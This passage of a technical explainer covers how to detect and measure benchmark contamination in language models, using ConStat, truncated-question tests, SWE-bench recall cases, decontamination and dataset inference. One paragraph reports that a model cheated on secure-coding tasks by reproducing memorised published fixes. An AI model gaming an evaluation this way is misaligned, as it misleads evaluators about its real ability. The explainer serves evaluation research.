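A clean copy that scores 95% can gain at most 5 points from a leak. Singh and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from contamination where they still had room to improve. If larger models already score near the maximum on the leaked benchmark, D can shrink with size even if they generalise no better.

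Unequal difficulty causes a similar problem. Under a standard logistic model of test scores, an improvement that raises a model's score from 50% to 60% on one test would raise it from 90% to only 93% on an easier one. D would then be 7 points with no leak at all. Subtracting the clean score corrects for different starting scores, but not for different gains from the same improvement. *GSM-Plus* has this problem too, since *GSM-SEM* (2026) notes that many of its edits change the calculation itself. The control helps because its gap difference shows how unevenly honest practice raises scores on the two tests. Other models' scores can also help to correct for difficulty.

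### Answers the scorer cannot read

A contaminated copy may give a correct answer in a form that the scoring software marks wrong. The Greek experiment did not involve leaks, but it shows how large this effect can be. On mathematics, the original Qwen model scored 92.9% and the released fine-tuned version scored 83.3%. But the fine-tuned model left out the requested answer line on 18.2% of the problems, against 3.3% for the original. Among answers that included the line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%, so the loss almost disappeared.

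That comparison has its own bias if models omit the line mostly on hard problems. Asking again in a simpler format is a better test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a 3.0-point loss on common-sense questions in all 12 of their fine-tuned models. The loss became a 1.7-point gain when they asked the same questions and required only a letter as the answer. But the simpler format has to suit the task. On a logic test with three options, even the original model scored below chance in that format.

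Format can reverse the result on seen items as well. Wei and colleagues leaked some WinoGrande items as multiple-choice questions and tested them as sentences with a gap to fill. Accuracy fell as the number of leaked copies rose, though a multiple-choice test might have shown recall. It is therefore worth testing seen items in both the leaked format and another, and counting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones.

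### Testing tasks until one falls

In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a task that the leak didn't affect has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant fall. Over 20 independent tasks of this kind, the chance of at least one such fall is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. If an experimenter tests 20 tasks and reports only the one that fell, the result is weak evidence that the leak hurt performance.

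Holm's method corrects for this by comparing the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies it to every comparison in a set, including any the user might have preferred to omit. The three copies add more comparisons, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to cover all of them in one calculation.

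These corrections make small losses harder to detect. An experimenter who expects a leak to lower scores by a point or two on many tasks should choose the tasks before training starts and test the change in their average score.

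## Testing a released model without a clean copy

Someone evaluating a released model usually has no access to its training data and no clean copy to compare it with. In the example with three copies, this evaluator would see only the contaminated copy's scores of 84% on the leaked benchmark, 58% on its sister benchmark and 62% on the unrelated task.

Comparing a model's scores on the leaked benchmark and a sister benchmark can still reveal a gain that doesn't transfer. For example, a model might score 84% on the leaked benchmark and 58% on the sister benchmark. If other models that score 58% on the sister benchmark usually score about 63% on the leaked one, this model's score is about 21 points higher than expected. A leak could explain the difference, but the developer may also have trained on many similar questions or released whichever version scored highest on the leaked benchmark.

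An evaluator can't tell from the 62% score whether the leak caused a loss elsewhere, because the model may never have scored higher. If the developer has published an earlier version that scores 70%, the evaluator can measure the drop, but any of the training between the two versions may have caused it. In the example, ordinary narrow training accounted for 7 of the 8 lost points. Tests on a released model can therefore measure inflation, but controlled experiments are needed to show that the leak caused damage.

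### How ConStat works

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, calling a model contaminated if its benchmark score is inflated and the gain doesn't carry over to a comparable benchmark. A model trained on leaked items is clean by this definition if it didn't gain from them. The definition can also count a model as contaminated when it was picked out of thousands for its high score, even if it wasn't trained on any test items.

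In Dekoninck and colleagues' test, the evaluator picks a reference benchmark that measures the same ability as the suspect one, and a varied group of reference models, then runs every model on both benchmarks. The researchers used 20 models from Meta, Microsoft, Google and other developers, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random.

The two benchmarks are rarely equally hard, so the next step is to work out which scores correspond. The evaluator sorts the reference models' scores on each benchmark and pairs them by rank, the lowest with the lowest and so on. These scores are invented:

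| Rank | Reference benchmark | Original benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% | 0% |
| 5th | 25% | 9% |
| 4th | 45% | 22% |
| 3rd | 60% | 37% |
| 2nd | 75% | 52% |
| Highest | 90% | 74% |

The two scores in a row need not belong to the same model. A smooth curve H through the pairs then gives the expected score on the original benchmark for any score on the reference benchmark. If x_k and y_k are the paired scores, the curve minimises

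Σ [y_k − H(x_k)]² + λ ∫ H″(x)² dx

The first term keeps the curve close to the points, the second penalises bends, and λ sets the balance between them.

The estimated inflation is the model's actual score on the original benchmark minus its expected score:

δ = S_original − H(S_reference)

In Dekoninck and colleagues' illustration, a model that scores 60% on the reference benchmark is expected to score 37% on the original, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. Subtracting one raw score from the other would have given only 12 points, because the original benchmark is much harder.

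Finally, the evaluator uses bootstrapping to check whether chance could explain the excess. Software recalculates δ many times, each time using reference models and questions drawn at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed. The lower limit of the 95% confidence range is twice the original δ minus the 95th percentile of the recalculated values. If that percentile were 50 points in the illustration, the lower limit would be 2 × 35 − 50 = 20 points. A model counts as contaminated if the lower limit is above zero.

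### Three kinds of contamination

The choice of reference benchmark determines which part of the inflation ConStat measures.

| Kind | Reference benchmark | Excess in the three-copy example |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax-specific | The same items, reworded | 6 points |
| Sample-specific | New items made the same way | 14 points |
| Benchmark-specific | A sister benchmark | 21 points |

Dekoninck and colleagues consider syntax-specific contamination the most serious kind, because the model fails as soon as the wording changes. The sample-specific test misses gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark, like Olmo 3's gains on MuSR. Detecting such gains requires a sister benchmark.

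Comparisons between sister benchmarks are also the easiest to misread. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 36.4 points higher than expected from its score on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. Dekoninck and colleagues don't take this as proof of a leak, because models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but had to choose an option immediately on MathQA, as they ran it. Phi-2's training emphasised reasoning, which helps only when the model can write it out.

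ConStat validated its tests by fine-tuning two small models on leaked items under many different settings, which gave 61 usable contaminated models. Each had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the other half showed the true size of the inflation. The sample-specific test caught 60 of the 61 models (98%), compared with 71% for the best rival method. The syntax-specific test caught 41 of the 46 models that had trained on the original wording (89%), compared with 85% for the best rival. Most of the rival methods could use clean items to set their thresholds. ConStat's estimates of the inflation closely tracked its true size (r² = 0.94).

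All 61 models had trained on leaked items, so these figures measure how often ConStat detects contamination but not how often it flags a clean model. The leaks were also recent and concentrated, and an old leak that later training has partly erased would be harder to detect.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimated a sample-specific excess of 8.3 points for Mistral 7B on GSM8K and 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC. The top three 7-billion-parameter models on a popular public leaderboard in May 2024 each had an excess of about 9 points on GSM8K. The leaderboard had thousands of entries, and people often chose settings for merging models based on benchmark scores, so selection alone could have produced some of the top three models' excess.

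### When the reference models share the leak

ConStat measures inflation relative to other models. Suppose a popular web page contains a benchmark's answers and every reference model gained 10 points from it. The whole curve H is then 10 points too high. A model with the same leak shows no excess, and a clean model appears to score 10 points lower than expected.

Dekoninck and colleagues point out that contaminated reference models only make the test less likely to flag a model. They also tested each reference model against the others, which led them to remove Mistral 7B. That procedure can find a single contaminated model but not a leak that all the models share. They argue that relative scores are enough for choosing between models. This is largely true, but such scores are not enough to decide whether models in general can now do a task.

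Models that finished training before the benchmark came out can't have trained on its leaked test data. But they are usually much weaker than the model under test, so a curve fitted to their scores may not extend far enough to predict that model's score.

As with the contamination-gap difference, a high δ can also come from an unusually weak score on the reference benchmark.

### Reworded and renumbered items

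Rewording a benchmark takes little work, and a sharp drop in score on the new version can suggest memorisation. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on MATH showed this drop. Larger models that have trained on a benchmark often still benefit from it on reworded questions, so rewording can understate the inflation. In Dekoninck and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.28 times as large with new items as with reworded ones, among models that both tests caught, so rewording alone would have missed more than half of it.

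The rewording itself can also cause a drop. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on both versions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and Qwen3-235B lost 13.5 points. But GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on its own rewordings, perhaps because they suited the model that wrote them, a bias that Dekoninck and colleagues also warn about. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored only 29.2% on the original questions, barely above guessing, which suggests the scoring software failed to read many of its answers.

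With 100 questions, each score also has a margin of error of about 9 points. So the experiment shows that wording affects scores, but not how much of the effect comes from memory.

Changing the numbers in a problem has a similar weakness, because the new calculation may be harder. In both cases, running several other models on the altered items helps. If they all lose 5 points, the alteration probably caused the drop.

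### New twins and newer questions

A better check is to write new questions using the original procedure. The makers of GSM1k tried to replicate how GSM8K was created so that they could compare models' scores on the two sets. Making the sets equivalent is difficult. Dekoninck and colleagues note that small differences between them might explain part of the score gaps, and that the comparison did not include a statistical test. Even a careful copy can be harder than the original, as happened when ImageNet was rebuilt.

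Benchmark makers could avoid the problem by setting aside a random subset of the items before publishing the rest. Any systematic difference between the two sets would then have to come from what happened after publication. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends this and notes that ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU all lack such a held-out set.

Another option is to use material that didn't exist when the model was trained. In *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) build a new test every six months from recent papers on the preprint site arXiv. The model has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the passage that comes next. The researchers use each test for one round of evaluation and then publish it so that others can check the results.

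To estimate how much a public benchmark overstates ability, they compare it with a new test from the same field. The main part of their measure averages this quantity over the pairs of benchmarks:

2 × (public score − new score) / (public score + new score)

A model that scores 80% on a public mathematics benchmark and 40% on the new test gets 0.67 on this measure. But solving mathematics problems and ordering sentences from mathematics papers are different skills, so a clean model might get 0.67 too. The measure is more useful for comparing models on the same pair of tests. Liang and colleagues found correlations of 0.61 to 0.76 between model rankings on their tests and rankings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. These correlations are evidence that the new tests measure something general, but not that the gap between a model's benchmark and new-test scores measures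 contamination.

### Truncated questions and Qwen2.5

An evaluator can also show the model the beginning of a question and see whether it writes the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* applies this test to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, and AIME is an annual American competition. The LiveMathBench problems come from a version released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5.

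| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen, 60% shown | Llama, 60% shown | Qwen, 80% shown | Llama, 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 3.8 | 65.8 | 17.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Given only 60% of each question, Qwen also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.0% of the LiveMathBench problems. This is hard to explain unless Qwen had trained on many of the MATH-500 problems.

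The last two columns show why the test needs a control. Given 80% of each question, both models completed some of the AIME 2025 problems, probably because many competition problems end in stock phrases. Reddy M and Karmakar ran a similar test without such a control. They removed one word from each of 513 MMLU questions, and on average the models restored 47% of the words exactly. They compared this with a chance rate of about 0.002%, which assumes a random pick from the vocabulary. But a reader can often work out a missing word from the rest of the sentence, so a clean model must restore far more than 0.002% of them.

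A model that can complete a test question has probably seen it, but this doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the score. Failure to complete the question doesn't rule out contamination, because the model may have trained on a reworded copy.

Earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 improved on MATH-500 even when RL rewards were assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. As further evidence about Qwen, *Reasoning or Memorization?* confirms this result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and reports little or no benefit for Llama. Much of Qwen's gain came from adapting to the prompt format, because the model scored badly with the official chat template and RL mostly restored the score it got without that template.

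To test Qwen on problems it couldn't have seen, the researchers generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained it on either 700 five-step problems or 700 ten-step problems. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. The researchers conclude that memorised answers explain the earlier success with random rewards.

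The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The paper's own explanation is that GRPO's limit on each update favours tokens that are already likely. The limit is 20% above the token's old probability. For a token at 0.85, that is 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never stops random rewards from raising it. For a token at 0.5, the limit is 0.6. Memorised answers have high probabilities, but so do the answers to easy problems. Training with random rewards on short calculations that Qwen already gets right would distinguish the effect of memorisation from that of high probability alone. The completion results are better evidence of a leak because they don't depend on this argument.

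### Recalled fixes in SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage even over one that can repair the bug. Each task describes a bug and provides the code that contains it, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the description. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails.

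GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a new parameter, "edit_only", that the task description didn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that this parameter had appeared around version 4.1 of the software.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A model might pass some flawed tasks by luck, but there was little room left for honest improvement.

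GPT-5 had the correct fixes when it got other models to recite them, so it could have revealed parts of them. OpenAI therefore used another model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand. These examples are good evidence that the models had seen particular tasks, but they don't show how many points recall added to any model's score.

OpenAI has stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. The same questioning on SWE-bench Pro found rarer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its results page for the benchmark.

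Recall also affects other programming tests. The security company Endor Labs ran Claude Fable 5 on 200 tasks that measure whether a model writes safe code. It confirmed that the model cheated on 38 of them, almost always by using a published fix it had memorised.

A difference in scores is weaker evidence of contamination than a fix the model recalls from memory. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) compares benchmark tasks with matched controls from public sources. Every estimate showed better performance on the benchmark tasks at finding the right file to edit, but the main intervals all included zero. The paper adds that such a gap wouldn't show that training contamination caused it.

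### Removing the leak's effect at answer time

Some methods try to stop a model from using memorised answers during the test. Chai and colleagues propose DeconIEP, which keeps the question's wording but slightly changes the embeddings that represent it inside the model. A small second network calculates these changes, and each number in an embedding can change by at most a fixed amount. They train this network to bring the contaminated model's output probabilities close to those of a less contaminated reference model, as measured by KL divergence.

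They report that DeconIEP removes much of the inflation and costs less accuracy on clean inputs than earlier methods. One of those, TED, adjusts a model's answers after sampling many of them. Its results on leaked items with Mistral-7B show how far a corrected score can miss, in both directions:

| Benchmark | Clean model | Contaminated model | Contaminated model with TED |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 97.6% | 53.5% |
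| MMLU | 45.1% | 89.2% | 22.4% |

The corrected TruthfulQA score is still inflated by 25 points. On MMLU, the corrected score is half the clean score and lower than guessing would give.

DeconIEP needs access to the model's internals and a reference model with the same architecture. Chai and colleagues use the model as it was before fine-tuning, which works if the leak happened during fine-tuning. If the leak happened in pretraining, the reference model was trained on the leaked data too. Pulling the model's answers towards the older version could also undo real progress along with the memorisation, since fine-tuning may have taught the model something useful about the task.

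### What developers disclose

Only the developer can search the training data, so its report on the model (the system card) can contain evidence that no outside test would find. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects an earlier statement that Anthropic had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Anthropic had also trained it on the public test set. The reported scores came from a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. This rules out direct recall, but the model had still trained on public puzzles from the same benchmark.

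Anthropic found many images from the MMMU-Pro benchmark in the training data for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Section 6*, a web summary of the results in the model's *System Card* (April 2026). It left that benchmark out because equally hard replacements would be difficult to make, but it did make altered questions for CharXiv, a test of reading charts. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on the altered ones.

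This is reassuring but not conclusive. Every model did slightly better on the altered questions, so those questions may be easier, and the difference in difficulty could hide a small amount of inflation. ConStat's correction for difficulty would address this.

For the SWE-bench tests, Anthropic filtered out apparently memorised solutions at a range of thresholds, and Mythos Preview scored higher than the other models at every threshold. This result depends on how well the filter detects memorised code.

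Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) omits results for SWE-bench Verified. It reports that Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 67.4% on DeepSWE, whose makers wrote every task from scratch to avoid contamination. The 14-point difference isn't evidence of a leak, because the two benchmarks aren't equally hard.

The card also shows that recent questions may still overlap with the training data. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% without tools on 49 mathematics problems drawn from paper abstracts posted in June 2026, the month its training data ends. Anthropic says that some of the abstracts may have been in the training data and that it hasn't checked.

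### Why detecting the data itself is unreliable

Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The standard sign is an unusually low loss on that text, but many texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. Dataset inference therefore combines weak signals from hundreds or thousands of texts and compares the suspect set with texts that the model definitely hasn't seen.

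Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results (60%) were correct. The table shows two of their experiments. The first tested Pythia models on samples from the Pile, the public collection those models had trained on. The second tested OLMo 2 models on the training and test splits of GSM8K, MMLU and DROP, of which the models had trained only on GSM8K's training split.

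| Method | Pythia, correct out of 32 | OLMo 2, correct out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 | 12 |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 | 13 |
| CoDeC | 16 | 9 |
| Always answering "not trained on" | 16 | 15 |

On the OLMo 2 benchmarks, an auditor who cleared every model without running a test would have beaten all three methods. (The GSM8K test split was too small for post-hoc dataset inference, which cost it three cases.)

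Dataset inference works only if the suspect texts and the unseen texts come from the same distribution. It wrongly flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP for every OLMo 2 model, probably because a benchmark's training and test splits differ in difficulty or style. Post-hoc dataset inference has a language model write the unseen texts instead. A generator trained on only 2,000 samples produced poor imitations, which a classifier could tell from real text without any information about the suspect model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on almost the full data, the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

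CoDeC adds another example from the same dataset to the prompt and measures how often this lowers the model's confidence. The added example usually helps with unfamiliar data but helps less if the model has already learned the dataset. In the Pythia experiment, CoDeC flagged every sample, whether or not the model had trained on it. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend CoDeC only for spotting unusual models on a given dataset.

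*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) sorts failures like these into two groups: samples too small to reveal the leak, which more data fixes, and comparison sets that don't match the suspect data, which it doesn't.

One test for multiple-choice benchmarks needs no comparison set. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (Ni, Kong and colleagues, 2024) puts the four options of a question in all 24 possible orders and flags the question if the model assigns the published order the highest probability. After Llama 2 7B was trained once on 500 MMLU questions, the test flagged 62% of them. The paper's figures imply that it also flagged about 20% of the questions left out of that training, compared with the 4% expected by chance. The model may have seen those questions in pretraining, or the published order may be more natural, as when the options are numbers in ascending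 order.

All these methods struggle when leaked data appears only once or twice in training. *Excess Separability* cites an experiment that looked for traces of training in a model's internal activity and reached an AUC of only 0.54 after one exposure and 0.52 after two. Yet a single copy raised some scores in the *Hubble* experiments, so a leak can inflate a score without being detectable by this method.

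### An order of tests

An evaluator with limited means can start with the cheapest checks and stop when the answer is clear enough for the decision at hand.

1. Read what the developer discloses about the benchmark. If the training data are public, search them for reworded copies as well as exact ones.
2. Give the model truncated questions from the benchmark and from a similar one published after its training ended. A large difference, like Qwen's 54.6% against 0%, is strong evidence of exposure. No difference means little.
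3. Run the model and 10 to 20 reference models on the benchmark and on a sister benchmark with the same answer format, and count unreadable answers separately. Use ConStat to estimate the excess. Published scores can replace some of these runs if the settings match.
4. If there is an excess, run all the models on newly written items of the same kind and on reworded originals. An excess over the reworded items points to memorised wording. An excess over the new items alone points to memorised content, and an excess over only the sister benchmark points to practice with the benchmark's style.
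5. If the weights are available, fine-tune every model on the same task data, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, to see whether an advantage from practice disappears.
6. Try dataset inference only if the benchmark's makers kept back a random part of the items, and answer-time decontamination only if an earlier, cleaner version of the model exists.

Someone who can run only one of these should choose the third, because it measures whether the score predicts performance on a different test of the same ability. It can't reliably detect small differences. With 500 questions in each benchmark and scores near 60%, the choice of questions alone gives the excess a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so an excess of 3 points doesn't justify accusing a developer of training on test data.
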